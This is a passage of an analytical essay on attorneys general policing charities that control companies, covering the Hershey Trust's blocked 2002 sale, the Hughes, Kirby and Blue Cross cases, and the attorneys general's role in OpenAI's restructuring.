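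Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified and that it would be "desirable" to change that, but they saw no need to do so within days or weeks. They mainly argued that the public at large is "the ultimate beneficiary" of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its purpose, and that it has no claim on the jobs the charity's investments happen to support.

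The trustees had the stronger argument. If everyone who gains economically from a charity's property were its beneficiary, an attorney general could object when a hospital sold an office block. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way on the sale, but calls the attorney general's handling of the legal battle "outrageous". Klick and Sitkoff cite a 2007 American Law Institute draft that uses a thinly disguised Hershey as an example. The draft concludes that the school's board may sell, because keeping control of the company for the town's benefit is not one of the charity's purposes.

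Fisher's stronger arguments rested on Milton Hershey's history and Pennsylvania's unusual law. Morgan noted that Hershey had put his school, factory and workers' homes in one place, had kept the company's shares in the trust until he died in 1945, and had set up other charities for local residents. This raised the question of whether he would have wanted the trustees to sell. Before 1999, Pennsylvania had never required trustees to diversify property that a founder had given them. When legislators introduced that duty, they exempted existing trusts, which the trustees' adviser did not know. Klick and Sitkoff answer that all trustees still owe a general duty of prudence, which will usually require diversification.

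Morgan also questioned why the trustees wanted to sell all their shares, an issue that concerned the school more than the town. With 77% of the votes, they could have sold some shares and kept control, and they had not explained why they didn't plan to. They probably wanted to sell everything because buyers pay much more for control than for a minority stake. But Morgan was entitled to ask whether a one-off premium was worth giving up control permanently.

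The appeals court avoided the main legal question. President Judge Colins wrote for the majority that it only had to decide whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds", and it found that he did, largely because nobody could reverse a completed sale. The court told Morgan to rule on the merits within 30 days. Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that an attorney general may challenge an agreement trustees have made, but may not act as a co-trustee while they are still deciding. Otherwise, he argued, the office could involve itself in the decisions of every charity in the state.

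Pellegrini's rule would keep attorneys general from interfering in board decisions, but it might also mean that they act too late. The trial court had heard that the trustees would probably sign a contract within a day or two of receiving the final bids. The trustees abandoned the sale before Morgan could rule, so no court decided whether harm to a town can justify stopping an otherwise lawful sale.

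### What the intervention cost

Klick and Sitkoff tried to measure the damage with an event study, a method that economists use to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. It assumes that share prices quickly absorb public information, so that a surprise shows up in the price on the day. The difficulty is that prices also move with the rest of the market. Klick and Sitkoff therefore looked at the 100 trading days before the announcement and estimated how Hershey's daily return usually varied with that of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

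expected Hershey return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to those 100 days. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and on an ordinary day it should be close to zero.

On 25 July the shares rose 25.3%, although the market's movement implied a fall of 0.2%. The abnormal return was therefore 25.5%, about 21 times the standard deviation over the earlier period. The abnormal return was minus 11.8% on 18 September, the first trading day after the trustees gave up. It was minus 4.7% on the day of the injunction, followed by a rebound of 3.0% the next day.

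A single company's shares can jump for many reasons, so Klick and Sitkoff also ran the test on 600 randomly chosen days from the years before and after. The price moves at the announcement and the cancellation were far outside the normal range. The fall on the day of the injunction was much less unusual, with about a 9% chance of a move that large on an ordinary day.

Klick and Sitkoff interpret the results as evidence of agency costs, the losses that arise when people manage property for someone else and have little reason to get the most out of it. If the trustees had been using their votes to make Hershey's managers run the company well, investors would have had no reason to pay more for the shares when they learned that the trustees planned to sell. Investors may instead have expected savings from a merger, or a buyer who would overpay. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees could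 have captured any of these gains for the school by selling, so they were giving up money by keeping the shares.

At the closing price on 25 July, all of Hershey's shares were worth $10.7 billion. Blocking the sale cost shareholders an estimated 25.5% of that, or $2.7 billion. The trust owned just under a third of the shares and bore the same fraction of the loss. Klick and Sitkoff put the trust's loss at $850 million, or about 15% of the trust's value, by using a stake of 32% and rounding down. That stake includes a few shares that the trust company held for other trusts, but using 31% would hardly change the result. The rest of the $2.7 billion fell on other shareholders, whom an attorney general supervising a charity has no duty to protect, so only the $850 million bears on whether Fisher served the school.

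Both figures are somewhat too high because Klick and Sitkoff applied the percentage gain to the share price after the rise instead of the price before it. Shares in three of the six competitors they checked (Cadbury, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra) also rose unusually on 25 July, and adjusting for that lowers Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%. The first row below is their estimate. The other rows are calculated from their returns, the share prices and a count of about 137 million shares.

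| Measure | All shareholders | The trust, at 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Klick and Sitkoff: 25.5% of the value after the rise | $2.7 billion | $850 million |
| 25.5% of the value before the rise | $2.2 billion | $700 million |
| 22.6% of the value before the rise, allowing for competitors | $1.9 billion | $620 million |
| Abnormal fall when the trustees gave up | $1.2 billion | $380 million |
| Wrigley's bid minus the price before the announcement | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

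The fall in the share price in September probably understates the loss, because investors had already marked the shares down for the risk that the sale would fail. Klick and Sitkoff distrust Wrigley's bid as a measure of the loss, since Wrigley's managers may have been overpaying to build an empire. That is a fair objection to using the bid to judge whether society lost anything, but a school selling its shares has no reason to mind if the buyer overpays, at least for the part paid in cash.

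### The case for Fisher

How much of the loss Fisher caused is uncertain. The injunction barred a sale only until Morgan had ruled, and the trustees ended the auction themselves. The shares fell much further when the auction ended than when Morgan issued his order. Still, when ten trustees voted to end it, they had been under attack from both candidates for governor, and a court order kept them from accepting any offer. It is hard to believe the vote would have gone the same way without the lawsuit.

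A better defence is that the pupils lost very little. Klick and Sitkoff themselves accept that another $850 million would not have affected the trust's ability to run the school from day to day. A charity with far more money than it needs can also bear more risk. But the surplus could have paid for more places, and the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. The money seemed not to matter partly because the trustees lacked ambition.

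Klick and Sitkoff calculate that protecting the town cost the trust about $67,000 per resident, or $62,000 per Hershey employee. If a buyer would have cut all 6,000 jobs Fisher claimed, the trust gave up about $117,000 per job, using the lower estimate of $700 million. Wrigley, however, had promised to keep the factories open. The protection did not last. In 2007, Hershey announced plant closings, layoffs and a new factory in Mexico while the trust still controlled it.

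A share price does not capture everything that residents stood to lose. When the study came out, August Memmi, a Derry Township supervisor, told Florida Trend that if Hershey went away, "we lose that identity". Klick and Sitkoff's claim that stopping the sale destroyed $2.7 billion of social wealth is also open to doubt. Some of the expected gain may have come from wages that a buyer would no longer pay, or from the buyer's own shareholders, and moving money from one group to another does not make society richer.

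Even so, the deed had promised the town's residents nothing, and for their sake Fisher probably cost the trust several hundred million dollars, though it did not urgently need the money. Unlike the pupils, the residents could vote in November. Fisher may have sincerely believed he was protecting the public, but an attorney general concerned mainly with the school would have pressed the trustees to diversify and to admit more children. The case shows that an attorney general can stop a multibillion-dollar sale within weeks, and may do so for local interests at the beneficiaries' expense.

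The Hersheys' deed was narrow enough for outsiders to see when an attorney general was serving someone other than the pupils. This would be much harder to see with OpenAI, because its mission to benefit all of humanity also covers the workers and taxpayers of California and Delaware. The dollar estimates would not apply well to OpenAI either. Control of a chocolate company helped the pupils only by bringing in money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to use its control to pursue the mission directly. An attorney general who blocked a sale of that control might be protecting the charity's purpose even if the sale would have made the foundation richer.

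### A law made to fit one trust

On 6 November 2002, the day after the election, Pennsylvania's governor signed a law that incorporated much of Fisher's argument into the rules for trustees. Fisher's office had begun drafting it in August. Trustees of a charitable trust must now consider an asset's "economic impact as a principal business enterprise on the community" when they make investment decisions. The law also required trustees to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling a controlling stake that had come from the trust's founder. If the attorney general objected, the trustees had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary to keep the company viable and to protect the trust's assets or purpose. Marion Fremont-Smith, a leading scholar of charity law, saw the law as a perversion of what many donors intend.

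Legislators softened the law in 2004. Under the revised text, published in Justia's *2021 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2021), the trustees must give the attorney general at least 60 days' notice before completing a deal that would end their voting control, and the company must give its Pennsylvania employees 30 days' notice. The attorney general then has 30 days to go to court. If the office does nothing, the trustees may complete the deal after the 60 days.

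The revision also moved the burden of proof from the trustees to the attorney general. The attorney general must now show, on the balance of probabilities, that the company does not need the deal to remain viable and that the court must stop the deal to prevent harm to the charity's purpose or a breach of the investment rules. Those rules include the effect on the community, so harm to the town now counts under the statute.

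This power is stronger than California's 20-day notice rule, which adds no grounds for objecting, but it covers very few charities. It applies only to a trust that has most of its beneficiaries at a principal location in Pennsylvania and holds a majority of the votes in a publicly traded company that the trust's founder gave it. The statute also protects trustees from liability if they sell, at a commercially reasonable price, shares that they don't need for control, so the Hershey trustees can partly diversify without a dispute.

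Fortune (2016) reported that Hershey accounted for more than two-thirds of the trust's investment holdings. The share had been 57% when Attorney General Mike Fisher's office called the portfolio imprudent.

### Four attempts to reform the board

The attorney general's office had other disputes with the trustees, mostly about how they ran the charity. In 1994 the trust settled an investigation by promising, among other things, to limit board members to two five-year terms. In the summer of 2002, as he came out against the sale, Fisher announced a settlement of the alumni association's complaints about conflicts of interest. The state's supreme court confirmed in 2006 that the association could not itself enforce the trust.

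Kathleen Kane, a later attorney general, made another agreement in 2013. It followed an investigation into claims that board members were paying themselves too much and had bought a golf course with school money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016).

By February 2016 the office thought the trust had broken that agreement. Mark Pacella, the official in charge of supervising charities, wrote to the trust about "apparent violations". As The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, he demanded that it remove three board members and cut the board's pay. He also wanted the members to personally repay hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees, and he threatened to sue if the trust did not meet some of his demands by 31 July.

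The legal fees came from a feud on the board, whose members had spent more than $4 million of the charity's money since mid-2015 on law firms that investigated other members, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Critics assail Kane's latest attempt to reform the Hershey School board* (2016). One inquiry examined how a member's son had obtained a summer internship with one of the trust's money managers. It cleared the member and cost $650,000, or about $38,000 a page.

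Kane announced a settlement on 29 July, two days before the deadline. Five long-serving members would leave by the end of 2017. Future members would serve for at most ten years, with a possible one-year extension, and would earn $110,000 a year, plus $10,000 for chairing a committee. The board would grow from nine members to 13, and the attorney general would get 30 days' notice of new appointments. The members did not have to repay anything. Kane said the legal fees arose from a "legitimate dispute", and she took it as a good sign that her office had not needed to sue.

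Former pupils who had campaigned for reform were furious. One of them, Joseph Berning, called the agreement "riddled with loopholes", noting that it required only "best efforts" to keep the board at 13 members. Kane was in a poor position to insist on more because she was awaiting trial and could not practise law, so her deputy had to sign the agreement. A jury soon convicted her of leaking grand jury information and lying about it, and Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* notes that she then resigned.

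The ten-year limit is the most telling part of the 2016 settlement, because the attorney general's office had already obtained the same promise from the trust in 1994. Successive attorneys general let it lapse. Two of the departing members had joined the board in 2001 and another in 2003. Stopping the 2002 sale took less than a month, but that sale was on the front pages and had thousands of opponents. A term limit doesn't attract that kind of public attention, so somebody in the office has to remember to check it.

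### Mondelez's two approaches

The 2016 investigation overlapped with a new attempt to buy the company. In June Mondelez, the maker of Cadbury chocolate and Oreo biscuits, offered $107 a share, or about $23 billion. Hershey's board refused. No bidder could succeed without the trust, which by then held 30% of the company and 81% of the votes (DuVall, 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*). Kane said her investigation did not involve the company, but many on Wall Street expected Mondelez to raise its offer while the trust's board was in disarray. Mondelez gave up at the end of August.

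Mondelez's offer allows a rough check on the 2002 decision. Hershey split its shares two for one in 2004, so Wrigley's $89 bid was equivalent to $44.50 a share in 2016. Mondelez was offering 2.4 times as much. The S&P 500 rose by about the same multiple between the two bids, excluding dividends. The trust therefore did about as well by keeping Hershey as it might have done by selling and investing in the whole market, which gives Fisher's defenders some support. But for 14 years the trustees had run the risk of holding mainly one company, with no obvious extra return. Robert Sitkoff, co-author of the event study, was still telling reporters in 2016 that the portfolio faced "needless risk".

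Mondelez tried again in late 2024. According to press reports that December, the trust rejected a preliminary offer because it was too low. Neither approach led to a deal that the trustees would have had to report to the attorney general under the 2004 law.

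## What happened when other charities sold or gave up the companies they controlled?

The Hershey trustees still control their chocolate company, but other charities have sold or given up a company or a large block of shares. In three of those cases, two in Delaware and one in California, courts and regulators faced questions that OpenAI's restructuring later raised again.

### Hughes Aircraft and the missing trustee

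In 1953 the film producer and aviator Howard Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware charity for medical research, and gave it all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, a defence contractor. *The Richest*, a 1986 New York Times article by Brinkley, attributed the gift mainly to trouble with the Air Force, which was threatening to cancel its contracts with Hughes. The gift also saved him millions of dollars in tax. The institute spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year.

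Hughes made himself the institute's only trustee. Its charter let him name a successor or decide how to choose one, but he had done neither when he died in 1976. That left an executive committee he had appointed in control of the institute. Whoever controlled the institute also controlled Hughes Aircraft, which had 64,300 employees by 1982.

Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, Hughes's cousin and the administrator of his estate, sued in the Court of Chancery in 1978, asking it to appoint a new trustee. Lummis wanted to be the trustee, but the judge soon removed him from the case for lack of standing. According to the court's decision in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust, because suits by other interested people would lead to "confusing and vexatious litigation".

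Meanwhile the committee had amended the charter to abolish the office of trustee and take over its powers. It relied on a sentence in the bylaws that let it act as trustee "in the absence of a Trustee". The case depended on whether Hughes, who by then dealt with his executives almost entirely through aides, had ever approved that sentence. Because the bylaws were in the official minute book, the court presumed that he had, and the attorney general had to prove otherwise.

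In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), Delaware's attorney general used circumstantial evidence to show that Howard Hughes had not approved a disputed sentence in the institute's bylaws. Hughes had signed the resolution adopting the bylaws two weeks before a lawyer drafted the sentence. Nobody remembered hearing that he approved it, and in 1970 he had angrily ordered his staff to revoke earlier bylaws that contained a similar sentence. The committee that managed the institute argued that, even without the sentence, it had become the governing body when Hughes died. Chancellor Grover Brown of the Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed because Hughes had let the committee manage the institute but had kept control for himself. Brown declared the added sentence void and concluded that the court would have to name the trustees.

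Brown accepted four nominees from each side, and those eight elected a ninth, according to a letter from the institute's research director, Cahill (1985). Brinkley reported that the attorney general's deputy, Bartholomew Dalton, had spent days searching lists of rich and influential Americans for people "not intimidated by large sums of money". The four from the attorney general's side included Lummis, who the court had found had no right to sue. The eight court-appointed trustees could serve for life, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, so the attorney general had a great deal of influence over the board when they were chosen but very little afterwards.

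In January 1985 the new trustees decided they had a legal duty to diversify, as the Hershey trustees would in 2002. The Internal Revenue Service was also pressing the institute because it thought the institute did too little research to deserve its tax status. The trustees invited sealed bids and chose General Motors, which offered $5.2 billion in cash and stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). Hughes Aircraft was California's largest industrial employer, and GM said it would keep the company intact under its existing managers. No attorney general appears to have tried to stop the sale.

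The institute's budget grew from $4 million in 1975 to $230 million in 1988, according to Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. Spending tripled between 1981 and 1983, before the sale and while the case was in court. Brinkley reported that the institute's officers hoped the increase would help sway the judge.

The Hughes case shows that Delaware's attorney general can get a court to fill empty seats on a charity's board, even when the board controls a huge company. It is weaker authority for removing directors who hold their seats lawfully. The company, like Hershey, served its charity only as a source of money, so its sale is a poor guide to OpenAI.

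### A family foundation's stock swap

In 1985 the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware charity, owned 15% of Alleghany, a holding company. These shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Federal law taxes private foundations that own too much of one business, and the Kirby Foundation had to cut its stake to 2% by 1986. It swapped roughly 1.1 million Alleghany shares, worth about $86 million, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned.

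Fred Kirby, the founder's grandson, was both chairman of Alleghany and president of the foundation's board. His three siblings were the other directors, and all four owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. They sent the foundation's longtime lawyer to negotiate but did not authorise him to look for other buyers. Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, and the lawyer wanted a premium because Alleghany would save $26 million in tax. After several weeks they settled on the market price.

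The siblings later fell out. Fred Kirby had secretly made his wife and children members of the foundation, which let them vote for its directors, and in 1986 they voted his siblings off the board. The siblings sued. Charles Oberly, Delaware's attorney general, joined their case and also challenged the swap, which the siblings had approved. He lost at trial and on appeal, but the Delaware Supreme Court accepted some of his arguments in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991).

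| Oberly's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Trust law, which almost forbids self-dealing, should apply | No. The founder chose a corporation and the more flexible rules that come with it |
| The directors had a conflict of interest | Yes. All four owned stock in the other party |
| The directors had to prove that the swap was fair | Yes, but Oberly's own evidence had proved it for them |
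| The foundation should have looked for other buyers | No. Any other buyer would have wanted a discount |
| Such a large block deserved a premium | No. It did not bring control, and selling so many shares would push the price down |
| Alleghany should have shared its tax saving | No. Congress gave that benefit to the company |
| The foundation needed a banker's opinion on fairness | No. It would have cost a lot and changed nothing |
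| Fred Kirby wrongly entrenched his family | No. He had harmed his siblings, not the foundation |
| He broke the charter by remaining the only member for 11 years | Yes, but he had since appointed the others, so it was too late for a remedy |
| He wrongly voted the foundation's shares to put himself on company boards | No. Nobody had contested those elections, and the votes did the foundation no harm |

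Under *Kirby*, a conflicted deal can stand if a neutral body approves it, either independent directors or a court. The foundation had no independent directors, so its board had to satisfy a judge that both the bargaining and the price were fair. If independent directors approve a deal, the attorney general has to prove something is wrong with it. The court said it would still examine their approval more closely than it would at an ordinary company, and that the approval would not be binding if the deal clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets.

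In a footnote to the opinion, the court said that Delaware courts have "the power and the duty to remove a faithless fiduciary" from a charity. This is useful because the state's removal statute doesn't mention the attorney general, and it may help a future attorney general more than anything Oberly won. But the court didn't need to decide the point, so a later court could treat it as a passing remark.

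The court's test for price was lenient, because it treated any price above what the foundation could have got elsewhere as fair. If another buyer had demanded a 10% discount, the foundation would have got $78 million elsewhere. Alleghany could have paid up to $112 million, the market price plus its tax saving, without losing money on the swap. A price halfway between those figures would have been about $95 million, or $9 million more than the foundation received. Under the court's test, $79 million would also have been fair, provided that the foundation's lawyer had bargained hard.

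Oberly asked the court to add independent directors, who would then decide whether the swap had been fair. He did not try to cancel the swap or remove the existing directors. The justices pointed out that this remedy made little sense if, as he claimed, the deal was unfair and the directors were disloyal.

Oberly also argued that the strict trust rules should apply because it was unfair to make a charity's beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official", in this case himself. The court replied that Delaware law gives the attorney general the job of protecting them, and that someone would have to enforce the stricter rules too. It added that an attorney general who fails to challenge a conflicted deal "would effectively ratify it". A decision not to sue can therefore end the matter for everyone, so it matters how carefully the office examines the deal first.

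The Kirby Foundation had to sell its shares by a deadline, and the shares did not give a buyer control. A fair price should be higher when a charity controls the company and is free to keep it. The court's reasoning about overlapping boards applies more directly to OpenAI. The court thought a seat on Alleghany's board could have given a foundation director a motive to favour Alleghany, and the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group had almost the same members when the recapitalization closed.

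### Blue Cross of California

Many American health insurers began as nonprofits, and some became for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s. A nonprofit that converts is supposed to hand over its full economic value so that its charitable work can continue, usually through a new foundation. States have a claim to this money, but Governing's *Stinging the Blues* says "they have to ask for it."

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit, moved business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of the subsidiary's shares to the public for $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Blue Cross paid nothing to charity because it was still a nonprofit, and state regulators approved the arrangement. In 1994 the California Department of Corporations decided that it had itself failed to protect the charitable assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million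 to a foundation, but the department refused, and Blue Cross eventually agreed to give up all its assets, worth over $3.2 billion (Consumer Reports, 2013).

The first offer was about 3% of what the public finally received. Some of the difference came from WellPoint's growth during the negotiations, but the offer was far too low even at 1993 market prices. Blue Cross kept about 80% of WellPoint, so investors had presumably paid $517 million for the other 20%. At that price, Blue Cross's stake was worth roughly $2.1 billion, or about 20 times its offer. The regulators could see this without much expertise because the stock market had already priced the company. They later hired independent consultants to value it, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004).

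Blue Cross paid cash and shares to two new foundations that make grants for health. Under the plan WellPoint announced in 1996, shareholders would receive $10 in cash per share, and most of that cash would go to Blue Cross as the majority owner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). The California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. Conversions created more than 20 foundations in California, with combined assets of over $7 billion, more than half the national total, according to the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy*.

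People who want attorneys general to be tough on OpenAI often cite Blue Cross, but Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, turned down the $100 million. The attorney general's office had a smaller part, which included setting a minimum that the Endowment had to spend. Mendoza was in a stronger position than an attorney general usually is, because the conversion needed his approval.

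Blue Cross's structure is a closer match to OpenAI's. Blue Cross had put its business into a subsidiary and argued, in effect, that the charity had given nothing up because it still existed. California eventually rejected this argument. OpenAI's nonprofit also kept its legal form while its business moved into a company with outside investors, so the nonprofit's survival alone does not show that the public got full value.

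The Blue Cross case is a less useful guide to what should happen to control of the company. The two foundations received money to spend on health, and the insurer continued as a for-profit company. That may be a good trade if the aim is to pay for clinics. But a state can reject a conversion even if the price is fair. By 2003, Maryland and Kansas had rejected proposals from their Blue Cross plans, according to Gray's *In This Issue* (2003).

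### What is control worth?

The usual way to value a private company is to look at what investors pay for similar ones. Hughes Aircraft earned $266 million in 1984, and investors valued many of its competitors at 10 to 15 times their profits. On that basis, Hughes was worth between $2.7 billion and $4.0 billion. GM paid between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion more than that.

Part of the extra was a control premium, the amount a buyer adds for the power to run a company. Share prices normally leave this out because they are the prices of small stakes. But GM also hoped to use Hughes's electronics in its cars, and analysts thought it was overpaying. GM may have come to agree. The Los Angeles Times' *GM Asks Partial Refund on Hughes Aircraft Deal* (1988) reported that it went to arbitration three years later to get some of the money back. Hughes's accounts would have been a much worse guide than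 its competitors' share prices, because they showed a net worth of only $1 billion, less than a fifth of what the institute received.

The calculation is harder when a charity gives up control but keeps its shares. Suppose a charity owns 30% of a company and appoints the company's whole board. The company is worth $10 billion under the charity's control and would be worth $12.5 billion if the other owners ran it. That 25% gain is close to the jump in Hershey's shares when its trustees announced a sale in 2002. At the start, the charity's shares are worth $3 billion and the other owners' shares $7 billion.

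If the charity hands over control and asks for nothing in return, its shares rise in value to $3.75 billion and the other owners gain $1.75 billion. The charity could bargain for part of that gain, because the other owners need its consent. They would still be better off if they gave it most of the $1.75 billion, in cash or extra shares. The table shows the results of different bargains if they paid in shares.

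| Bargain | Charity's shares are worth | Charity's stake |
|---|---|---|
| The charity is no better off than before | $3.0 billion | 24% |
| It keeps its stake and gets nothing extra for control | $3.75 billion | 30% |
| It splits the $2.5 billion gain equally with the other owners | $4.25 billion | 34% |
| It gets the whole gain | $5.5 billion | 44% |

A charity's negotiators should aim for the lower half of the table, because the price test in *Kirby* would guarantee the charity only the top row. If a judge considered only the money, any stake above 24% would beat the charity's next best alternative, which is to keep control of a $10 billion company. The charity could then give up control and end with a smaller stake than it started with, and the price would still pass the test. An attorney general who wants more must negotiate for it before the deal closes, or argue that control had a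 value to the charity beyond the money.

The company might be worth $2.5 billion more without the charity because new managers would cut waste. In that case, the charity gives up only its share of the gain by leaving. But the company might also be worth more because the charity had been making it do things investors disliked, such as delaying a product to test it. The premium then partly measures what the mission was costing investors, and a high offer is a reason for an attorney general to worry.

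No formula can determine how much money would make up for losing that kind of control, but the board can make the comparison concrete. In the example, splitting the gain equally leaves the charity with $1.25 billion more than it had. Spending 5% of that each year would fund about $62 million in extra annual grants. The directors would have to explain why those grants would do more for the charity's purpose than the power to choose who runs the company.

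## How did the attorneys general change OpenAI's restructuring plan?

Under OpenAI's first plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company and used its shares to pay for grants. Thirteen months after news of the plan broke, OpenAI completed a different deal. The nonprofit kept control and owns more of the company than the first plan reportedly offered, but it lost its right to the profits above investors' caps. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California probably did more than anyone else to save the nonprofit's control, but it is much less clear that they got it a fair price for those profits.

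### The first plan

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI would move control of its main business from the nonprofit to a for-profit PBC, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. In early October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. Their investment would reportedly turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. Jennings opened her review on 9 October in response to news of the plan.

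Bonta told Fortune that his office's investigation lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began in the spring of 2024, before the plan was public. On 6 December one of his deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would restructure, which assets would leave the nonprofit and what they were worth. Lamerdin pointed out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation dedicate its assets "irrevocably" to its charitable purpose.

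OpenAI published the plan on 27 December. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to work on health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares and that its existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of those financing the mission. The founders had intended roughly this restriction. The board could already consider investors' interests when this helped the mission, but it could not put them first.

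### Critics who wanted different things

A coalition of California nonprofits and foundations asked Bonta to intervene in January 2025. In San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition said the plan violated charitable trust principles "on its face". By April the coalition had about 60 members and had filed a petition that required Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

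The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out the coalition's full case. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit subsidiary. The petitioners accepted that this was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board kept control, which the new plan would take away. They argued that Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, after pressure from Microsoft and from employees with financial stakes, showed that the board could not protect the charity's assets even with full legal control.

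The petitioners also objected to OpenAI's 2020 change to its stated purpose. In its original certificate of incorporation, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would publish its technology for anyone to use. In the new version, it promised only to distribute the technology. The petitioners called this an illegal diversion of assets that donors had given for the earlier purpose. This was one of their weaker arguments, because "when applicable" had always given the board a lot of discretion, and they admitted that open-source AI carries risks.

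The petitioners asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and transfer the charitable assets to one or more independent nonprofits. They modeled their request on the Blue Cross conversion of the 1990s.

Eight days later, Jennings and Bonta received an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The signatories argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because a charity with billions of dollars to spend could no longer buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also warned that if the nonprofit lost its authority over the company, the attorneys general would lose theirs too.

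The petitioners wanted to take the assets away from OpenAI's board, while the letter's signatories wanted the nonprofit to keep control under a stronger and more independent board. The two arguments are hard to reconcile fully. If the events of 2023 showed that the board could never overrule the company's managers, then its control did little for the public, and a large endowment for an independent charity might have been better. The signatories' position made sense only if the attorneys general could make the board use its power.

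### The reversal in May

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and after "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. OpenAI also confirmed in the announcement that it would abolish the profit caps.

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition, telling Bonta it was "just not true" that the company planned to eliminate the nonprofit's control. The denial was accurate by then, but it would not have been when the petitioners wrote, because they were describing the December plan.

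The lawyers had a better answer about 2019. They said the nonprofit had not given anything away, because it had exchanged its assets for a stake in the subsidiary at a price based on an independent valuation and had kept the right to any profits above the caps. They also cited the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser, as proof that a charity can pursue its mission through a business. The comparison is limited because Mozilla's foundation owns the whole company and has no outside investors to satisfy.

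Supporters of the restructuring mainly argued that OpenAI could not otherwise afford to compete. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure. A charity whose company falls far behind will have little say over how AGI turns out. This is a serious argument for offering investors ordinary shares, but it doesn't show why the nonprofit had to give up control, and OpenAI had just decided that it could offer the shares while the nonprofit kept control.

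The Delaware Department of Justice says that the May decision followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's account is similar, but it had good reason to credit them because it was waiting for them to clear the deal. The board may also have had its own reasons to keep some form of control. In February, a group led by Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover.

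Even so, the attorneys general were probably the main reason the plan changed. The petitioners could not sue to enforce the charity's mission, and special voting rights that the board adopted as a takeover defence could have disappeared once the threat passed. Jennings and Bonta could ask a court to stop the deal, and both had been questioning OpenAI for months. But the talks were private, so this is an inference from who had power over the deal and when the plan changed.

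The May announcement left "control" undefined. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that even if the nonprofit appointed the PBC's directors, they would still have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If they put profit first and the nonprofit dismissed them, their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. The group asked the attorneys general to make the mission the directors' first duty in every decision. By October, the attorneys general had secured this for decisions about safety and security, but not for others, such as lobbying.

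The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors; can stop unsafe releases |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
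| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | Go to shareholders | Go to shareholders, but the nonprofit has a warrant |
| Nonprofit's reported stake | About 2% | About $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or about $130 billion |
| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | The PBC, by default | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

Not For Private Gain still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission, but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. It credited the attorneys general with extracting 20 concessions.

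### What each side could threaten

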